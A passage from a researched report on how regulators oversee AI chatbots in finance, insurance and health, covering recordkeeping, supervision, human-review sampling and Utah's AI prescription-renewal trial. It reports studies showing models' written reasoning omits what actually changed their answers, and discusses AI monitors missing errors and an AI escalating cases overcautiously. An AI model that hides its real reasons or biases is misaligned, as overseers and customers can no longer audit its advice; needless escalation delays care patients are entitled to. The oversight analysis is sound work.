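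The same rule sets a small precedent for keeping a system's settings. Brokers produce reports of unusual activity in customer accounts. If a broker has changed its computer system within the past 18 months and can no longer reproduce an old report, it must be able to provide the parameters that generated it. The SEC has not extended this duty to advice, though a firm that changes its chatbot may likewise be unable to reproduce the advice it gave earlier.

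A firm that kept everything might still not get the same answer again, because the software picks words partly at random. The firm could, however, run the saver's conversation a thousand times and count how often the assistant asks about debt. No firm can do that with a human broker, so good logs could make a chatbot's advice easier to investigate than a person's. But to rerun the conversation, the firm needs the old model as well as its version number, and suppliers often retire models within a couple of years, before the three-year period ends.

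### Why a model's written reasoning is a poor record

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A stored copy of that text may not record the real reason for the advice, because experiments show that it can leave out what changed the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern.

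*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested reasoning models by slipping hints into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may differ. The result still matters for advice, because a model that had learned to favour the bank's own funds might write several sensible paragraphs about diversification without mentioning that preference. A fee-swapping test would be better evidence of bias than those paragraphs.

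A firm might still want to store the model's reasoning. If the reasoning includes the customer's card debt but then doesn't take it into account, that is strong evidence that the model had the fact and did not act on it, but the absence of such a passage proves very little. Similarly, a British suitability report written by a language model may justify the recommendation well without describing how the model reached it.

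### The fines for unrecorded messages

The SEC has imposed large fines for recordkeeping failures alone. In 2021 it and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, fined JPMorgan $200 million because employees had discussed business on messaging apps that the bank did not record, according to Radical Compliance's *SEC Chair Talks Messaging Enforcement, Misses Point* (2025). Many similar cases followed. In 2024 the SEC ordered 26 firms to pay a combined total of nearly $393 million, and in January 2025 it fined another dozen $63 million, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*.

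The SEC (2026) counts 95 messaging cases since fiscal year 2022, with penalties totaling $2.3 billion, or about $24 million a case. It did not have to show in any of them that a message had cheated anyone. By comparison, Delphia paid $225,000 for false claims about its AI, though most of the firms in the messaging cases were far larger.

The SEC's current leadership has rejected the campaign. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said in October 2025 that the handling of these cases was "not the way a regulator should act" (ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Chief Texting Crackdown Went Too Far*, 2025). In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Uyeda said the agency would no longer prioritise cases involving only unrecorded messages (Nicodemus, 2026). In April 2026 the SEC said the 95 actions had identified no direct harm to investors and had not benefited them.

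Radical Compliance argues that the cases were about accountability, not technicalities, and the JPMorgan case supports that view. The SEC found that the bank had answered some of the SEC's subpoenas without searching employees' personal devices, so investigators in other cases may have missed evidence. Missing records also make it harder to find out whether anyone was harmed, which weakens the SEC's point that it identified no harm.

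Rule 17a-4 itself has not changed. The SEC can generally seek penalties for five years after a breach, so a firm that stops storing its chatbot's conversations in 2026 could have to answer to different commissioners in 2031. FINRA has not followed the SEC's change of focus, according to *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* (Sullivan, 2026). In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA still criticises firms for not keeping posts that paid influencers made on their behalf.

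The rules may soon become narrower. Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI and the Future of Investment Management* (2026) reports that Brian Daly, who heads the SEC's investment management division, acknowledged in February 2026 that the agency had not clarified which electronic communications advisers must keep. Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda* (2026) reports that the SEC aimed to propose changes to both the broker and adviser rules in October 2026, but that practitioners put little faith in such dates. The SEC does not appear to have published either proposal by early December.

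In *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), SIFMA, the main trade association for American securities firms, proposes that firms need not keep "any inputs into and outputs from any artificial intelligence platforms or tools". It argues that these are not communications between natural persons. That is a fair argument when an employee asks a model to summarise a long report. Applied to a firm's customer-facing chatbot, however, the proposal would mean that a broker who recommends a fund by email has to keep the email, but a broker whose chatbot recommends the same fund need not keep the chat. SIFMA points out that firms would still have to supervise their communications and could keep more than the minimum, but the firms with the worst chatbots would have the least reason to keep more.

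### The case against keeping everything

There are good reasons not to store every word. The Investment Adviser Association and the Investment Company Institute, which represent advisers and fund managers, told the SEC that keeping more records for longer increases the risk to clients' privacy and security. The Investment Adviser Association's *IAA Supports Modernizing Recordkeeping Requirements* (2026) adds that AI increases this risk by generating more data, and that excessive retention can make important records harder to find. Both groups would benefit from lighter rules, but their privacy concern is reasonable, because stolen chats would reveal much more than account numbers.

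A patient who asks a clinic's AI assistant about a rash may also mention an affair, her drinking or her sister's diagnosis. A doctor would leave most of that out of the notes, but a transcript preserves it. American health privacy law requires the clinic to protect the transcript and report a breach, but reporting it does not make the details private again.

Under European and British data-protection law, a firm may keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose, and health data get extra protection. People can ask a firm to erase their data, but the firm may refuse if the law requires it to keep them. A British investment firm can therefore keep a chat about a client's order for five years, even if the client asks for it to be erased. If the firm stores extra logs only because they are good practice, it needs another justification, such as defending a possible legal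 claim. Regulators who want firms to keep such logs would do better to require them than to recommend them.

A large archive of chats also increases a company's risk in litigation, because opponents can demand relevant records and search them for mistakes. People with no part in the dispute can be affected too. In the copyright suit that The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. The order stopped applying to new chats that September, but the court later required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

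These objections apply mainly to the conversations. The system prompt, model version and settings normally contain nothing about any customer, and one copy covers every chat that took place while they were in use. The law clearly requires firms to keep the conversations, which are the most sensitive part of the record, but mostly leaves out the parts that would be cheap and harmless to store. A firm could keep those parts for years, keep full chats that led to a recommendation or an answer about symptoms, and delete chats about opening hours quickly.

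### General-purpose assistants

No financial, insurance or health rule requires OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to keep a conversation about savings or chest pain so that a regulator can examine it. How long the conversation is kept depends mostly on the company's own policy, general privacy law and the user's choices. OpenAI's policy says it normally deletes a ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. The Florida pastor who is suing over ChatGPT's medical advice will probably need his own chat history to show what it told him. A user who clears her history to keep her symptoms private may be deleting her only evidence of the advice she received.

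## Who answers for the chatbot: supervision, vendors and human review

Suppose a 56-year-old woman asks the assistant in her broker's app whether she can withdraw $50,000 from her individual retirement account (IRA) without a tax penalty. The assistant replies that the penalty stops at 55, so she withdraws the money. But for an IRA the age is 59½, and she owes a 10% penalty, or $5,000. The exception at 55 applies only to workplace plans, and only to people who have left the employer.

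The broker kept the chat, so nobody can dispute what the assistant told her. But the broker bought the assistant from a software vendor, which had built it on an AI developer's language model. The developer had updated that model a week earlier.

### The licence holder answers for its tools

Financial, insurance and health regulators all look first to the licence holder, whoever made the tool. They enforce this in different ways.

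Under FINRA Rule 3110, an American broker has to write down its supervisory procedures, appoint a qualified supervisor for each type of business, and review its correspondence with customers. A supervisor may delegate the review but remains responsible for it. Notice 24-09, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), adds that a firm should evaluate a generative AI tool before deploying it. The notice covers third-party tools, so the broker cannot excuse a chatbot's wrong answer about an IRA withdrawal by blaming the vendor. But Rule 3110 requires only a reasonable system, and a single wrong answer does not prove that the firm failed to supervise. FINRA would want to know whether the firm had tested questions about withdrawals and how quickly it noticed the mistake. More firms now face such questions, as a quarter of FINRA's members have reported using generative AI, twice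 the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026).

The UK also holds senior managers personally responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other FCA-authorised firms since 2019, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in an area the manager is responsible for, the regulator can penalise the manager, but only if it proves that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

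In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB properly supervised a supplier. The supplier, a sister company, ran the platform that TSB moved its customers' accounts to in 2018, and many customers could not use their accounts after the move. A manager whose bank launches a chatbot should probably be able to show who tested it, what the vendor had to report about updates, and what the bank did about complaints. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain how much assurance it expects from senior managers who oversee AI. The FCA's examples of good practice from October add no requirements, so managers still have to work out much of this themselves.

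American insurance regulators concentrate on the insurer's governance and records. Under the NAIC's model bulletin of December 2023, which interprets existing insurance law, an insurer should have a written programme for its AI systems, run by senior managers who answer to the board. It should investigate vendors before buying from them and seek contracts that let it audit vendors and require them to cooperate with regulators. The bulletin also lists documents that a state may request in an examination, and an insurer that relied on a vendor's assurances would have few of them to provide.

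In health care, responsibility usually falls first on a licensed individual. A doctor who signs a treatment plan drafted by software is responsible for it, a position the Federation of State Medical Boards took on AI in April 2024. A hospital is also liable for its employees' negligence and can be liable for its own. Holding an individual responsible works when a clinician reads the output. If a clinic's chatbot answers a patient and no clinician sees the exchange, a medical board has no obvious person to discipline, though the patient can still sue the clinic.

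### Model risk management at banks

Banks have the most developed method for checking software that makes predictions. Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. Federal supervisors issued guidance on managing this risk in 2011 and replaced it on 17 April 2026. The current version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the same main steps. The table shows how these steps apply to a credit-scoring model, which predicts who will repay a loan, and to a chatbot.

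| Step | Credit-scoring model | Chatbot built on a supplier's language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory: list each model with its purpose and owner | One entry, which changes when the bank rebuilds the model | The model, the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the connected tools can all change separately |
| Validation: independent experts check the design and test the results, normally before first use | They test the model on past loans that it has not seen | They can test only a small share of what customers will ask, and may not learn how the developer trained the model |
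| Monitoring: compare results with what happened | If the model predicted that 4% of borrowers would default and 7% did, something is wrong | Somebody has to read the answers and judge them |

Validation before launch works poorly for chatbots. Suppose a bank runs 3,000 realistic test conversations in March and finds no serious mistakes. It can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such conversations go seriously wrong, but at 50,000 chats a day that could still mean up to about 50 serious mistakes daily. If the developer updates the model in June, the March results apply to a version customers no longer use.

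The bank can reduce this problem by keeping to one fixed version of the model and rerunning the whole test before accepting another. But developers retire old versions, and the test covers only the questions somebody thought to include. A tester who knew the IRA rule might never think to ask about it at age 56, when the model confuses two rules.

The April guidance does not oblige a bank to do any of this. It excludes generative AI, and its definition of a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates would fit a chatbot poorly anyway. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC states in its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance, though supervisors can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law. The agencies also plan to ask the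 public for information about banks' use of AI.

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners. The title is the term that a recent executive order substituted for "artificial intelligence". Examiners may classify a system by how much harm its failure would cause and how much it can do on its own, regardless of its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments could therefore count as riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

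According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may adapt its validation to how fast a system changes, how much its output varies and how much it depends on a supplier's updates. Monitoring may cover average performance as well as rare events that could do serious harm. This approach suits a chatbot much better than a single check before launch, but the framework sets no enforceable standard and guides only the OCC's own examiners. States supervise about 79% of American banks, and Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the state agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers in September.

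### The NAIC's evaluation tool

State insurance examiners are trying out the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a common set of questions in four parts. In Exhibit A, an insurer reports how many AI systems it uses and which of them affect consumers or its finances. Examiners can then ask about its governance (Exhibit B), its high-risk systems (Exhibit C) and the data behind them (Exhibit D). No state has to use the tool, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025).

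Twelve states, including California and Colorado, began piloting the NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool in March 2026. According to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), they have used it in examinations of how insurers treat customers, in financial examinations and in general inquiries. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, advises insurers to treat a request as if it were an early examination, because their answers may influence what examiners look at later.

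Insurers resisted the tool, as Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. Their trade groups complained mainly that it covered too much, would take a lot of work to answer and might expose confidential information. The complaint about scope has some merit, since insurers have priced policies with ordinary statistical models for decades. Commissioner Houdek replied that the working group had kept the scope broad to collect as much information as possible and would narrow it after the pilot, according to the February minutes (NAIC, 2026). The group also discussed wording clarifying that the governance questions create no new requirements.

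By August the NAIC had renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. The pilot was to run through September, and a new draft was due for public comment that month, according to Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026). The NAIC does not appear to have published findings by early December.

Regulators may learn little about chatbots from the pilot. Scott Kosnoff, a lawyer at Faegre Drinker, told Law Week Colorado that insurers use AI for underwriting, pricing, evaluating claims and detecting fraud (*Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*). A customer-service assistant does none of those things. An insurer might give it one line in Exhibit A, although a wrong answer about flood cover could leave a homeowner unable to rebuild.

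### Who pays when the model is wrong

The woman with the IRA can bring a claim against her broker in FINRA arbitration. Whether the broker can recover the money from the vendor depends on their contract, and software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. If 100 customers each lost $5,000 and the broker pays $120,000 a year for the assistant, that cap would leave the broker $380,000 short. The vendor would face a similar cap under the developer's terms. The broker's own insurance may not help either. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) cites a report that standard policies leave significant gaps for lawsuits over generative AI.

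She would struggle to sue the vendor or the developer directly, because she has no contract with either for the assistant and American courts often reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss. A patient injured by a wrong dose has a better chance, because the maker of a defective product is liable for physical injury, though courts disagree about whether software is a product.

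There are good reasons to hold the firm responsible. It chose the chatbot, profits from it and can switch it off, and the customer needs one party to pursue. But the firm cannot inspect or repair the model, and the developer, which can, bears little of the loss. A large bank may be able to negotiate audit rights and notice of updates, but a brokerage with twelve employees will get the standard terms. The table shows how far each regulator's authority extends beyond the firm.

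| Regulator | Its power over the AI supplier |
| --- | --- |
| FINRA | None, unless the supplier is a member |
| SEC | Only if the supplier breaks securities law itself, or knowingly or recklessly helps a firm to break it |
| Federal bank supervisors | They can examine companies that perform certain services for banks, under a 1962 law |
| State insurance commissioners | Mostly indirect, through the insurer's contract |
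| FCA and PRA | Mostly indirect, except that they oversee the resilience of suppliers the Treasury has designated |
| FDA | Full device rules, if the software is a medical device |
| State medical boards | Only if the supplier practises medicine without a licence |

### Critical third parties in the UK

British regulators gained some direct power over suppliers through the critical third parties regime. The Treasury can designate a supplier if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover the British or European businesses of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and firms informed during major incidents.

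In *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the FCA says that designating a supplier as a critical third party does not authorise it, and that oversight covers only the resilience of its services. Firms remain responsible for managing their suppliers. The FCA's *Critical third parties* list includes Google and Microsoft, which supply language models as well as cloud computing, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The Treasury Committee had recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026).

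The regime would apply if a designated supplier's service failed and the assistants at forty banks stopped working. Whether it would apply is much less clear if the service kept running but an update made all forty assistants give the same wrong answer about pensions. Each bank would then answer separately to the FCA for an error that none of them had caused.

### What human review can catch

Firms often promise that a person checks what the AI produces. The OCC distinguishes two kinds of oversight. A human in the loop approves an output before anyone uses it, while a human on the loop monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

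Suppose a bank's assistant handles 50,000 chats a day and a reviewer needs five minutes for each. Reviewing them all would take about 520 people working eight-hour days. Customers would also have to wait if reviewers had to approve every reply before it was sent. Full review is therefore realistic only for small numbers of important decisions, such as the first prescription renewals in Utah's trial.

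A 1% sample is 500 chats, which about five people can read. Now suppose the assistant makes the IRA mistake once in 10,000 chats, so that five customers a day receive it. Each of those chats has a 1% chance of landing in the sample, so the reviewers find one about every 20 days, after some 100 customers have received the wrong answer. They could also be unlucky. The chance that the sample has included at least one of the first *n* mistakes is

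1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is only 63% when *n* is 100. It reaches 95% at about 300 customers, or 60 days. And this assumes that reviewers recognise the mistake whenever they see it.

Random sampling works much better on common faults. If an update spoiled 2% of all chats, the first day's sample would include about ten spoiled chats. For rare faults, a firm has to choose which chats to read. The table compares three ways to use the same five reviewers.

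| What the reviewers read each day | Mistakes found, out of five |
| --- | --- |
| 500 chats picked at random | 0.05, or one every 20 days |
| 500 of the 2,500 chats that mention retirement withdrawals | 1 |
| About 500 chats that a second AI model has flagged | 4 |

The second row assumes that the bank guessed correctly which topic to worry about. The third assumes a monitoring model that reads every chat, catches 80% of the mistakes and wrongly flags 1% of the good chats. That is plausible, but a monitor built on a similar model may have learned the same wrong rule about IRAs. It would then flag none of these chats, and the reviewers would have no sign that anything was wrong. Pieces Technologies' doctors had the same problem. A bank should therefore keep some random sampling, which also gives it an unbiased estimate of how often the assistant makes mistakes. If a broker uses AI to review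 correspondence, FINRA expects its procedures to address the reliability and accuracy of that model too.

### Why reviewers approve too much

The monitor in the table flags about 504 chats a day, and 500 of them are fine. A reviewer who approved every flagged chat without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time. People also get worse at finding things when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

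AI suggestions also influence experts. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%.

Heavy workloads make this worse. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. No language model was involved, but on paper each rejection had human review.

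FINRA prohibits the crudest version of this by requiring a firm to record who reviewed a message, when, and what it did about any significant problem. Merely opening the message does not count as review. These records still cannot show whether the reviewer was paying attention. Airports test that by inserting images of fake weapons into the scanner feed, and a bank could similarly plant chats with known mistakes in the reviewers' queue. If reviewers caught only half of the planted mistakes, the 20 days in the earlier calculation would become 40. Few firms have even adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI, according to *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026).

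No American financial regulator has set a sample size or a deadline for finding mistakes, and Rule 3110 lets firms decide how much correspondence to review based on risk. A firm's response to a mistake should matter too. The brokerage can search its stored chats for other customers who received the IRA answer, which a branch manager could not have done with a broker's phone calls. It would have to act quickly, because a customer can usually avoid the penalty by putting the money back within 60 days.

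## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Anyone may explain what a blood pressure drug does, but only a licensed prescriber may authorize another 90 days' supply. In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system authorize renewals (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). The system belongs to Doctronic, whose chatbot already discussed symptoms with the public and offered $39 video visits with doctors. In the trial's first phase, a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Most of the dispute is about whether and when that check should stop.

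### What the agreement changes

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator relaxes specific rules for one supervised trial. Utah's legislature created a sandbox for AI in 2024 and let a new Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" with companies in any industry. The Office's director, Zach Boyd, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the sandbox is for products that current law forbids or does not clearly allow.

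The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains Doctronic's terms. Despite its title, all the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI authorises renewals under the agreed procedure. The agreement lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and the Office can end it at any time for any reason. Under the statute in FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements*, the state can also remove a company immediately for breaking the terms, a power much like revoking a licence.

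Each renewal still carries a prescriber's name. A medical board would normally discipline a doctor who only lends that name, relies on the AI and has no contact with the patient, but the Division promises not to. Doctronic becomes responsible for running and monitoring the system, and injured patients keep their right to sue.

Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that the agreement defines responsibility in advance, so doctors and pharmacists can take part without risking their licences. The agreement does this for their dealings with the state, but less so for lawsuits, because it does not say what a patient must prove after an AI makes a mistake. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts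 have not worked this out, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them. Doctronic says it has a malpractice insurance policy that covers its AI.

### From request to pharmacy

Suppose a woman in rural Utah has run out of refills for metformin, a common diabetes drug. Doctronic must first tell her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data and how she can complain to the Office. She then goes through these steps:

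1. An outside identity service confirms who she is.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or its label. Software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label is hers.
3. Doctronic looks her up in Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. If she has a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.
4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
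5. The AI compares her answers with clinical guidelines. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor.
6. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

She can ask for a doctor at any point. A renewal costs her $4, according to Medical Economics (2026).

The AI may renew about 190 medicines, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It may not renew controlled drugs, start a new prescription or change a dose. These limits rule out some of the worst mistakes, such as supplying opioids to someone addicted to them. But if a patient's dose has become too high, the AI has to detect this and escalate the case, or it will renew the same dose.

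### Three phases without pass marks

| Phase | Patients | When doctors check | What the company measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | The AI's approval rate, its agreement with doctors, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
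| 3 | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5–10% | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

The table follows the contract, but some reports differ from it. Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample in the second phase, and Medical Economics describes 250 reviews for each class of drug. In the Mills Review's terms, the doctor is an approver in Phase 1 and an observer by Phase 3.

The contract doesn't set a score that Doctronic must reach before moving to the next phase. The state has said only that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" in Phase 1. The state's second renewal trial, in which the company Legion Health renews some psychiatric drugs, does set scores. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it requires more than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Because the Doctronic contract has no such requirement,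 the Office has to decide whether Doctronic's results are good enough after seeing them.

### The first five months

Utah published results in May 2026, based on reviews by Doctronic's own doctors. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

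Fierce Healthcare also reports a 97% figure, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first doctor or a second one accepted it. The second doctor reviewed only cases the first had questioned, so this could only raise the score. The 91% is therefore the better measure of agreement. The table combines the figures.

| Outcome | Per 100 requests |
| --- | --- |
| AI recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 65.5 |
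| AI recommended renewal, and only the second doctor agreed | 4.3 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither doctor agreed | 2.2 |
| AI escalated, and the doctor thought it was right to | 19.3 |
| AI escalated, and the doctor thought it was overcautious | 8.7 |

In Phase 3, all 72 recommended renewals would go straight to the pharmacy, including the six or seven that the first doctor questioned. A drug was not necessarily dangerous just because a doctor wanted another laboratory result. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the risk in the disagreements reported about three months into the trial ranged from none to "minor-to-moderate".

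Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce calls the sample small. The trial was still in the phase that covers the first 250 patients, so there were probably a few hundred requests at most. If doctors had judged 200 recommended renewals, the margin of error on the 91% would be about four percentage points.

Before the trial, Doctronic's main evidence was a study, co-written by its founders, of 500 urgent-care video visits. Its AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of them. The 91% figure is well below that, though the two studies measured different things. It is also below the 98% threshold that Utah set for Legion.

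A more serious problem is that the doctors based their judgments on information the AI had gathered. Suppose a blood test last month showed the woman's kidneys were failing, which can make metformin dangerous, but she tells the AI that her tests were fine. The AI recommends renewal, a doctor reads the same interview and agrees, and the case counts as a success. The American College of Physicians (2026) told the state's medical board in June that agreement rates alone do not establish safety and an evaluation should also check whether the AI misses significant problems. The AI's recommendation may also have swayed the reviewers, as AI ratings swayed the radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

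Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would spare some patients an unnecessary wait, but it might also reduce the 19 escalations per 100 that doctors thought were right. Doctronic would need to measure agreement again after any change. The Office says it is in no hurry to reduce overcaution.

### What a clean record would prove

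By about three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the Office. Suppose the company finishes Phase 1 with 250 reviewed cases and still no serious incident. If the true rate of serious incidents is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 250 independent cases is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%

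With no serious incidents in 250 cases, the upper limit on the rate is about 1.2% at 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. This follows the rule of three, which puts the limit at about 3/*n* when there are no incidents in *n* cases. A rate of 1.2% would mean 120 serious incidents in 10,000 renewals. The true rate is probably much lower, since these are mostly familiar drugs that patients already take, but 250 cases are too few to show that.

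Even that limit applies to the AI and the doctor together, because in Phase 1 the doctor can stop a bad renewal. Patients first depend on the AI's decision alone in Phase 2, where 1,000 clean cases would give a limit of 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean cases. These figures all assume that someone notices and reports any harm, but a patient whose kidneys get worse over six months may never connect this with a renewal.

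### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, asking the state to suspend the trial immediately. The heads of the state's licensing division and AI Office refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

The Board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state did not dispute this, but replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the Board's role is advisory. The complaint can still be fair even if both statements are true. Under the contract, Doctronic's results will go to the medical board, so the Board had a part in the trial, and consulting it beforehand would have taken little effort. The Office has since set up a joint working group with the Board.

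The Board objected on medical grounds that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, including whether to adjust the dose, and that without one patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state pointed out that the AI asks about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients must see a doctor at regular intervals. Human renewals often fall short of the Board's standard too, since a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. But nobody has good national figures on how carefully doctors check renewals, so neither side can show that the AI is better or worse than ordinary practice. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks. Patients could miss those checks even if the AI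 handled renewals perfectly.

The state's best argument against suspension was that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That was a good reason to let Phase 1 continue, but it does not justify Phase 2, in which the pharmacy receives the prescription before a doctor reviews it. The American College of Physicians made the same distinction and asked the Board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe.

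The Board also suggested that financial motives had overridden patient safety. It gave no evidence, and the state replied that it has no interest in any company's finances. But the same department had announced the trial in January under the title *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The department both promotes its sandbox and judges the trials in it, so it has some reason to want them to succeed.

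### Access to health records

Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed metformin, but not what the patient's last kidney test found. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered three ways to deal with this gap:

- Option A would allow an AI renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's health record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment with one of its clinicians.
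- Option B would make Doctronic recommend one or the other, and record the reason if the patient refused.
- Option C would change nothing.

The Office recommended Option B, arguing that many doctors already renew prescriptions without full records and that a Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber. This is a fair answer to anyone who compares the trial with an ideal clinic. But an emergency refill covers a patient until she can reach her doctor, whereas Doctronic's service may replace that contact. The Office conceded that missing records matter most in long-term illness.

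Its main reason for rejecting Option A was that the list of permitted drugs already leaves out those for which records matter most. But the list includes metformin, for which kidney tests are relevant according to the memorandum itself, and levothyroxine, whose dose doctors normally adjust using thyroid tests.

The Office also worried that Option A would exclude patients without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of Utah adults. But those patients could have qualified by accepting the free appointment. Option A therefore seems better for drugs that need laboratory tests, while Option B seems sufficient for drugs like allergy pills.

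The rest of the memorandum was stricter. It proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and asking patients on certain blood thinners about bleeding before each refill. It also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. These terms were hard to reconcile with a contract that preserved patients' right to sue. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, later listed the removal of one drug, clearer liability terms and better record requirements among the changes to the trial.

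### Where the trial stands

About seven months in, Fierce Healthcare reported that the trial was still in Phase 1, and there seems to be no later report of a move to Phase 2. The trial's original 12-month term ended in October 2026, so it would have needed an extension to continue.

The Office has started an independent review, which the slides describe as validation of the reported data. That should show whether Doctronic counted its cases correctly. To find errors that both the AI and the doctors missed, the reviewers would also need patients' full records and some follow-up on their health. A third party has tested the system with hostile prompts and found potential vulnerabilities, but the Office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* reported a partnership with outside evaluators on 5 October, but no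 independent findings appear to be public yet.

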